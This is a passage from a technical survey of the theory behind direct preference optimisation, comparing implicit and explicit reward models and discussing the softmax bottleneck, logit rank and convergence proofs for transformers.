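Gradient descent then brings both losses to zero. The implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, counting each tie as half correct. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the maximum-margin direction ranks correctly, and possibly others.

The first result holds because the softmax normaliser cancels between the two responses in a pair, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the rows of W for other tokens. Those rows keep their initial values, so the implicit reward gap between two unseen tokens stays at zero. The second result follows from the theorem of Soudry and colleagues on logistic regression. It guarantees good generalisation only if the hidden embeddings already separate good responses from bad ones.

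The implicit reward's failure depends on the backbone being fixed. If W were fixed and the hidden embedding could move, training would move it along the difference between the unembeddings of "Yes" and "No". "Certainly" would then become more likely relative to "Nope" if its unembedding lay further in that direction than that of "Nope". Ordinary training changes both W and the backbone, so the implicit reward can generalise in a way that the theorem excludes. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a trainable backbone adds terms, and they rely on experiments to show that these do not remove the effect.

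### A test with paraphrases

In the most direct experiment, the researchers trained all the weights of four small language models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Preferred responses agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). The implicit and explicit rewards both ranked all the original responses correctly, even on new prompts. On paraphrased responses, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%.

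That is far below the 50% in the theorem, probably because of the wording. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", and so do both paraphrased preferred responses, such as "My response would be certainly". The paraphrased rejected responses begin with "I lean toward". An implicit reward that penalises "My" as a first word would rank the paraphrases backwards. This supports the claim that implicit rewards rely on superficial cues, but different paraphrases might have given a very different accuracy.

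### Results on six language models

The main experiments used six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with three training runs each. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They tested them on new pairs, on the same test pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and on mathematics and code. The table gives the average accuracy and the share of the 18 comparisons that each reward won, with differences of up to one percentage point counted as ties:

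| Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22% | 0% | 78% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
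| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 28% | 72% |

The explicit reward was clearly better on conversation, whatever the wording or language, but the implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues had found the explicit reward better on nearly all unfamiliar data, but their main tests used no dedicated mathematics or code datasets. The theory of token-level cues predicts that the explicit reward should lose its advantage when the subject changes, but it does not explain why the implicit reward would do better.

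The results on conversation are also weaker evidence for the theory than they first appear. If reliance on tokens were the main problem, paraphrasing should hurt the implicit reward more than the explicit one. But the explicit reward lost 6.5 points under paraphrasing and the implicit reward lost 6.7. Under translation into French, the explicit reward lost 10.7 points and the implicit reward only 3.0. Razin and colleagues reply that new responses from the same dataset already differ in wording from the training responses, so the implicit reward is at a disadvantage even on the ordinary test set. This is plausible, but it means that test set cannot serve as a baseline in which the tokens are unchanged.

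Lin and colleagues had found no such disadvantage on familiar data. The training procedures may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues trained for five epochs on a small dataset, until both rewards ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, whereas Lin and colleagues trained for one or two epochs.

The contrast was sharper after training on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both rewards reached about 97% accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench mathematics, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of wording within the same subject, the explicit reward reached 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. On code, the implicit reward won 89% of comparisons, with an average accuracy of 74.0% against the explicit reward's 60.4%. Neither reward averaged above 50% on the conversation data, so the win rates there mean little.

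Razin and colleagues also tested whether other differences between the two rewards could explain the results. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and they computed an explicit reward from the average of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the response. Neither change altered the pattern. They also asked the model whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward generalised much like the linear head, although it too is a token probability. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens rather than from using token probabilities in general.

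### Whether a model must generate answers to judge them

A rival explanation is that a model providing an implicit reward might have to learn a harder task than an explicit reward model does. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, which can be easier than producing them, while an implicit reward comes from a model that also generates answers. Others had used this explanation for why DPO often does worse than two-stage RLHF.

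Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can have a perfectly accurate implicit reward and still rarely generate a correct response. In a task where every response is either correct or incorrect, we can construct such a policy by multiplying the reference probability of each correct response by e^(δ/β), for some positive δ, and rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is then exactly δ above that of every incorrect one, so its accuracy is perfect. But the probability of generating a correct response rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β and the reference policy succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the new policy succeeds less than three times in a trillion.

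The theorem establishes that such a distribution exists, but not that a network can represent it. Exact reweighting may require next-token probabilities that are very hard to compute. However, a network could get the same ranking with less computation by checking only the finished answer. It could copy the reference policy until the answer is complete, then make the end-of-response token less likely if the answer is wrong. Lowering that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gives a wrong answer an implicit reward of −1.1β, while a correct answer keeps a reward of zero.

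They tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Finding one is NP-hard in general, but checking one is easy. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices, and the two responses listed the vertices in different orders, only one of which formed a cycle. After training Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs, they obtained these results:

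| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

Each implicit model had one attempt per graph, and these 1,200 attempts were probably enough to detect a success rate above 0.25%. The checking task may have been fairly easy. If the incorrect orders were random, about six of the ten steps in each would use a missing edge, so a rough count of missing edges would identify most incorrect orders. Even so, the experiment refutes the idea that an implicit reward can judge answers only if its model can generate them. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating answers may still explain why policies trained with DPO and RLHF perform differently.

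### A correct ranking of rewards and a wrong ranking of probabilities

The accuracy in these experiments is measured on implicit rewards, not on the probabilities of the responses. The implicit reward measures only the change from the reference policy. If the reference policy gave the rejected response a much higher probability, the implicit reward can rank the pair correctly while the preferred response remains less likely.

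Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy, which compares the policy's probabilities directly, more important in practice because developers generate text from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference policy. On common preference datasets, most of the public models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%. On one of these datasets, Tulu-2-DPO-7B scored 42% and Llama 2 7B Chat scored 40%. A model with low ranking accuracy may still be a good implicit reward model, because dividing by the reference probability removes the reference policy's preferences, including its tendency to give long responses low probabilities.

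Higher ranking accuracy does not guarantee better responses. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, its ranking accuracy and the win rate of its responses rose together at first. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. They suspect that widening the reward gaps too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

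### Later uses as a scoring tool

Developers still use implicit rewards because any DPO model and its reference policy provide one without further training. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) relates these rewards to contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are more probable under one model than under another, and trains a stronger model on the text this decoding produces.

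Implicit rewards still tend to do worse than explicit ones as general measures of quality. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward type.

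Much of the recent interest in the implicit reward is in using it to score the individual steps of a response. Its log ratio splits into one term per token, so it could provide feedback on each step without step-level labels. The reward also depends on the exact tokens, which is inconvenient in practice. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) separated reasoning steps with blank lines for most of the reward models it trained, but not for the implicit one, because the added tokens would have changed the probabilities that define its reward.

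A more basic problem is that training on whole responses constrains only the sum of the token scores. *rePIRL* (2026) points out that PRIME, a popular method of this kind, assumes that the final reward splits perfectly into rewards for each step. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that many splits fit the same outcome labels, so a high score may reflect formatting instead of sound reasoning. If the data covered every possible response, the sums would determine the policy and therefore every token's log ratio, but with real data, many different sets of ratios remain possible.

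Gao and colleagues keep the log ratio but train its average up to each position to predict whether the final answer will be correct. On ProcessBench, which asks a model to locate errors in a solution, their method reached an F1 score of 39.1 with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 27.8 for a DPO reward and 25.4 for an earlier implicit step reward. Much of the weakness on this task therefore came from the training target rather than the use of token probabilities.

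When an agent uses tools or talks to users, its next state depends partly on the outside world. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains step rewards for such agents with a DPO-type loss. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that random events prevent the intermediate values from cancelling, so the summed log ratios no longer give the reward of the whole interaction. Each log ratio still equals the advantage of the action, as in the token-level derivation of DPO.

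Oh and colleagues used this quantity to score agents without training a reward model, by comparing public models such as Qwen3.5-9B with their base versions. Across five benchmarks and four model families, this method outperformed dedicated reward models overall. The theorem requires the trained model to be the exact optimum for the chosen reference policy, but a public base model is often not the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. They also chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on a new task.

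## How close a transformer comes to each simplified model

Each simplified class keeps some parts of a transformer and drops the rest:

| Model class | What it keeps | What it drops | Prediction checked on a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular policies | The loss, the KL penalty and the choice of pairs | Every link between one prompt and another | Shi, Zhou and Du's mixed sampler did slightly better than sampling from the current policy |
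| Log-linear policies | Weights that responses share | Features that change, and a separate softmax for each token | Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss withstood flipped labels in GPT-2-large |
| Policies with few parameters | The network's gradients at the reference policy, and limits on what it can express | Large moves away from the reference policy | AuxDPO beat DPO when few weights were trainable, but also when all of them were |
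| ReLU networks | A non-linear score for each response | Next-token probabilities | None, since the evidence on the curl comes from human votes |
| Linearised networks | The gradients of the whole network at the start of training | Any later change in those gradients | A minority of pairs gained most of the influence, though the sigmoid alone could cause this |
| Freely moving hidden embeddings | The unembedding matrix and the softmax | The backbone, and most links between texts | CHES scores predicted which preferred responses would lose probability |

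The checks in the last column all test the direction of an effect, such as which sampler works better, and none test a rate of convergence or the size of an error bound.

### Universal approximation

A well-known theorem seems to give transformers the freedom of a tabular policy. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli et al., 2019) proves that transformers can approximate any continuous function that maps a sequence of n vectors from a bounded region to another sequence of n vectors. For any ε > 0, some transformer does this with an average error of at most ε. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units, but the theorem does not limit the number of layers.

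The proof builds a lookup table out of layers:

1. Feed-forward layers round every input number to a grid with spacing δ.
2. Attention layers give each position a number that depends on the whole sequence, so that "I" gets different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob".
3. More feed-forward layers turn each of these numbers into the required output.

If each token is a vector of d numbers, the grid has (1/δ)^(dn) cells, and the number of layers grows in proportion to n(1/δ)^(dn). Yun and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because the network must store a separate output for each cell. Ten tokens of one number each, with ten grid values per number, already give ten billion cells, which is more than the number of weights in Llama-3-8B.

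The theorem therefore describes what transformers can do when their depth can grow without limit, while DPO trains one network of fixed depth. The original derivation of DPO also needs the exact optimal policy, which a sequence of ever-deeper networks only approaches. In the theorem, each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, unlike in a language model.

Transformers need fewer parameters to approximate functions with more structure. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) reviews proofs that they can reduce the exponential number of parameters when the target function combines simpler functions in a hierarchy, or is smoother in some directions than in others. Some of those proofs replace softmax attention with a kind that is easier to analyze, though the paper's own construction uses softmax. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025)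 studies tasks that require D separate features of a sequence. With D heads, the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the sequence's length, but with fewer heads it can grow exponentially with length.

Nobody has shown that the optimal policies of RLHF have this kind of structure. The hardness results on looking ahead show that some of these policies cannot be represented by any transformer of reasonable size.

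### The softmax bottleneck

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows that the output layer limits the rank of the matrix of token scores, whatever the backbone. For N texts and a vocabulary of V tokens, the scores of all tokens after all texts form the N × V matrix HWᵀ. The rows of H are the N hidden embeddings, each with d numbers, and W is the V × d unembedding matrix. Every row of HWᵀ is a combination of the d rows of Wᵀ, so HWᵀ has rank at most d.

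The softmax barely changes this. For a fixed token c,

log( π(v | text i) / π(c | text i) ) = (W_v − W_c) · h_i,

because the normaliser cancels. These log-odds also form a matrix of rank at most d. A model can reproduce a set of next-token distributions exactly only if their log-odds matrix has a rank no higher than its hidden width.

Suppose the vocabulary is Yes, No and Maybe, and the right log-odds for two prompts are:

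| Prompt | Yes against Maybe | No against Maybe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 |

This matrix has rank 2. With a hidden width of 1, fitting the first prompt requires No and Maybe to have the same unembedding, so they are equally likely after every prompt, including the second. A width of 2 is enough, with W_Yes − W_Maybe = (1, 0), W_No − W_Maybe = (0, 1), and hidden embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2).

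Yang and colleagues argued that real language has a far higher rank than the few hundred dimensions usual at the time. They replaced the softmax with a weighted average of several softmaxes, which has no such limit. In a recurrent network, this reduced perplexity on a standard benchmark from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

The limit is less severe than the rank suggests if a model only has to get the most likely tokens right. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This is plausible because the unembeddings can be placed around a circle. A hidden embedding that points at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening that embedding raises the token's probability towards 1. *Language models suffer from a curse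 of ambiguity* (2026) considers texts with k equally good next tokens and proves that covering every possible set of k requires a width of at least 2k. A width of 4,096 is enough for any 2,048 equally likely tokens.

### What the bottleneck means for DPO

In the closed-form solution, the optimal policy's log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward gaps divided by β. For single-token responses, the reference policy and the trained policy each have a log-odds matrix of rank at most d. The trained policy can therefore match the reward gaps exactly only if their matrix has rank at most 2d. Lowering β doesn't relax this limit, because it changes the size of the required adjustment but not its rank.

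The bottleneck hardly restricts how well a model can fit its training data. To fit a prompt with one pair of single-token responses, the model only needs to produce one log-odds value, (W_w − W_l) · h. Even a width of 1 is enough if the backbone can move h freely and the two tokens have different unembeddings. The bottleneck affects the tokens that annotators never compared.

Suppose that all the unembeddings had length 1 and were at right angles to one another. Moving h along W_w − W_l would then raise the preferred token's score by 1, lower the rejected token's score by 1 and leave all other scores unchanged. The preferred token's log-probability would change in proportion to 1 − π_w + π_l, which is never negative, so the No and Never example, in which Yes gained probability, could not occur. But a hidden space of d dimensions can contain at most d directions at right angles to one another,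 and vocabularies are much larger than d. Some effect on other tokens' scores is therefore unavoidable, although it can be small if the unembeddings are nearly at right angles.

Godey and Artzi measured a related loss of gradient in ordinary pretraining. The gradient with respect to the scores has one entry per vocabulary token, and only its projection onto d dimensions can reach the backbone. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the part that the output layer blocks has 95–99% of the length of the full gradient. The blocked and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient, and the surviving part still has about 14–31% of the full length. They did not measure DPO gradients, which involve far fewer tokens when the two responses are short.

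Researchers could measure how much the bottleneck limits DPO. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) counts which tokens follow given texts in the training data, then fits the resulting distributions with a score matrix of rank 2,560, the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The rank is the only restriction on the fit, so the fit's error is an upper bound on the error caused by the bottleneck alone. Researchers could fit the optimal policy for a known reward in the same way.

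### Low-rank structure over whole responses

A log-linear policy needs features of whole responses, but the softmax bottleneck concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar limit over longer texts in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Their extended logit matrix has a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token v. Each entry is the model's score for v after the prompt and f, minus the average score of all tokens at that point.

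If this matrix had rank k, k numbers would summarise everything about a prompt that affects later tokens. Each score would be φ(x) · ψ(f, v), where φ(x) describes the prompt and ψ(f, v) describes the continuation and the next token. That is close to a log-linear policy with fixed features, although each token still has its own normaliser.

Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from text such as Wikipedia. The i-th singular value, which shows how much the i-th dimension contributes, fell roughly like i^(−α), with α = 0.536 for OLMo-7b. An untrained OLMo-1b had an α of 0.374, so the structure comes from training. They also show that it does not follow from the softmax bottleneck.

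If the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, while below 1/2 the necessary rank grows with the matrix. The measured exponent, 0.536, is only just above 1/2. If the power law continued forever, capturing half of the matrix's squared size would take a rank of about 8,600, and capturing 90% would take a rank of more than 40 trillion. With an exponent of 0.6, capturing half would take a rank of about 18. A constant rank can therefore be far too large to be useful, and the practical conclusion depends heavily on a small difference in the measured exponent.

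The same three researchers found a similar result with another measure in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025). In OLMo2-1b, the average error of the best fit fell roughly as rank^(−0.1), so raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes only 37% of the error. The paper proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn any model of approximately low logit rank by querying its scores, but the theorem applies only if the error falls much faster than it did in OLMo2-1b, as Golowich and colleagues acknowledge.

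In a more encouraging experiment on generating text, the scores for a target prompt were expressed as a weighted sum of the scores for other prompts, and a continuation was then generated by querying the model only on those other prompts. This worked even when the other prompts were nonsense made by shuffling tokens. Over 15 tokens, the results were closer to the model's own distribution than those of several baselines, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. However, finding the weights required querying the model on the target prompt with other continuations.

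These results describe models with fixed weights. The theorems on log-linear policies also assume that the features stay fixed during training. The linear relations between prompts were similar across different language models, so they might well still hold after fine-tuning. Comparing the extended logit matrix before and after DPO would test this. If the features stay fixed, the change in scores should be a combination of patterns that were present before DPO.

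### How one update reaches other prompts

Tabular convergence proofs, such as the one in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), assume that each response has its own parameter, so training leaves the policy equal to the reference policy on every prompt outside the data. Real DPO models improve on test prompts, so the tabular model of training is wrong for them.

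A gradient step on one preference pair changes another response's implicit reward in proportion to the inner product of the gradient of that reward and the gradient of the pair's reward gap (see the comparison with separate reward models). When the response and the pair have different prompts, this product is zero in a tabular model because each prompt has its own parameters. It need not be zero in a transformer, where different prompts share nearly all parameters.

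*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives the effect of a DPO step through the unembedding matrix when the answer is a single token. If the preferred answer is Yes and the rejected one is No, the step adds a multiple of the prompt's hidden embedding to the row for Yes and subtracts the same vector from the row for No. The log-odds of Yes over No on another prompt then change in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings.

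Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. A step that raises the log-odds of Yes by 1 on the first prompt raises them by 0.8 on the second. If the right answer to the second prompt is No, and its probability against Yes was 73%, the step lowers it to 55%. The same mechanism helps when both prompts have the same right answer, and it is how training on a few thousand comparisons can affect a model's behaviour in general.

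Fine-tuning changes a model's token scores even on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs a fine-tuned model and its base model on random web pages and records which tokens' scores differ most. Tokens that appear often among the largest differences indicate what the fine-tuning was for, although the method uses no prior knowledge of the fine-tuning's subject. The method would find no differences in a tabular policy. Applying it to checkpoints from a DPO run could show how far the updates spread beyond the training prompts.

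Sharing weights also undermines specific tabular theorems. For example, Shi, Zhou and Du's fast rates depend on correcting every reward gap equally strongly, but in a transformer, correcting one gap also changes others.

### Convergence proofs for attention

Mathematicians have proved convergence for some networks with attention, mostly with a single layer and an artificial task. The most general result on depth is in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026), which covers training all the layers of a softmax attention network together. The excess loss falls exponentially with the number of steps, apart from an error that shrinks roughly like 1/n with n training examples, and the bound does not get worse with depth.

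The task is linear regression on normally distributed inputs, and the network has no feed-forward layers. With many such inputs, softmax attention becomes almost a linear function of the query token. In one dimension, with one layer and unit variance, the excess loss simplifies to ½(uv − c)², where u and v are the two attention weights and c is the target. The loss again depends on a product of two weights, and it has a stationary point at (0, 0) that is not a minimum. The proof handles such problems with a special optimiser that rescales the weights and keeps certain matrices positive definite, so it does not cover ordinary gradient descent or Adam.

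*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) shows why attention has to be learned. Its model has one attention head and should output +1 if a word contains a particular symbol and −1 if not. Suppose attention is uniform and the output layer gives the symbol a weight of 2, with a fixed offset of −1. A word consisting only of that symbol scores +1, but a twenty-symbol word that contains it once scores 2/20 − 1 = −0.9, close to the correct output for a word without it. If the symbol gets 4,000 times the attention weight of any other, the second word scores 0.99.

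They prove that for any fixed attention, there is a symbol for which no output layer brings the loss close to zero. Training only the attention also fails, as does taking one attention step and then training the output layer. Training succeeds with one step on the output layer, one on the attention, and then further training of the output layer. A log-linear policy corresponds to training only the output layer, so the result is a reason for caution about theories that assume fixed features. A large model's pretrained features may already contain what a preference task needs, but the theorem shows that this is an assumption about the task as well as the network.

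*One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) analyses a model that has to predict the token that followed a trigger word earlier in the text. The proof replaces the attention matrix with one positive number per trigger word and normalises the gradient, and the loss then falls exponentially. With the full attention matrix and ordinary gradient descent, the weights can settle in a direction whose cosine similarity to the constructed solution is only 0.58, though this doesn't necessarily mean the loss is high. The theorem also requires orthogonal token embeddings, so the hidden width must be at least as large as the vocabulary, which removes the softmax bottleneck.

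Two results concern reinforcement learning, which is closer to preference training. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* proves a guarantee that holds only near a curve of equally good solutions. The curve exists because multiplying one attention matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trains a model by rewarding correct final answers on an artificial graph problem and proves a convergence rate for the model's attention weights. The proof relies on the task's symmetry to reduce those weights to three numbers.

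There appears to be no proof that gradient descent on the DPO loss converges for a model with trainable attention. Nika and colleagues prove their rate for log-linear policies. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) states a general rate for DPO, with excess loss of order 1/√T after T steps, but its argument does not analyse attention and has two gaps. First, it argues that the loss has a unique stationary point because the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. This does not follow for network weights. For example, if the policy depends on two weights only through their product, many pairs of weights give the same policy, so a stationary point need not be unique. Second, it applies a standard theorem for non-convex losses, which guarantees a small gradient but not a small excess loss.

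Even when a network can represent a solution easily, training may not find it. Godey and Artzi made up a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A width of 2 is enough to represent it, and their transformer had a width of 576. It learned the language with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate they tried.

### Which results carry over

The algebra of the DPO loss involves only the probabilities of responses, so it applies to every architecture, as does the curl limit. Experiments are needed only to measure how much the limit matters in practice. If the curl is large, the loss on repeated votes about the same three responses should level off above its theoretical minimum as models grow.

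Some facts about training are equally general. With a single pair and very small steps, the implicit reward gap u changes at the rate σ(−u) · ‖∇u‖², so it never decreases. Razin and colleagues use lemmas of this kind before they assume anything about the network. With several pairs, updates from one pair can reduce another's gap.

For any network that outputs token scores, *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds the DPO gradient by a multiple of the cube root of the variance in the network's predicted preferences. The claim that this holds for any such network needs checking, because every predicted preference is 50% at the start of ordinary DPO training. The variance is then zero, so the bound would make the gradient zero, but labelled pairs generally produce a non-zero gradient from the first step.

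Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, a policy with three responses, proves that DPO can lower the average reward even with perfect data. An output layer with a hidden width of 1 and fixed unembeddings of 1, −1 and 0 can implement this policy, but that does not show that a transformer with a width of 4,096 behaves the same way on ordinary data. To test this, researchers could treat a fixed reward model as the true reward, label pairs with its exact preference probabilities, and train several copies of a transformer that differ only in how often each pair appears. If the policy class contains the optimum and the pairs link all the responses, the copies should approach the same policy. If the average reward depends strongly on the counts even after long training, and sometimes falls below that of the reference policy, the counterexample describes a real problem.

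Rates of convergence are the least certain to carry over, because they depend on the parametrisation. The exponential rate for log-linear policies, for example, relies on the PL condition, which fails once features can move. It could still hold along the path that training actually takes. Researchers can check this by computing

‖∇L(θ)‖² / ( 2 · (L(θ) − L_min) )

throughout a run, with the gradient and the loss taken over the whole dataset. If the preference probabilities come from a known reward, the entropy of the labels can stand in for L_min. The true minimum cannot be lower than the entropy, so this can only make the ratio too small. A ratio that stays above some positive constant would justify an exponential rate for that run, provided the learning rate is small enough. A ratio that drifts towards zero while the loss is still high would suggest that training has reached a flat region,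 or that the network cannot fit the preferences.
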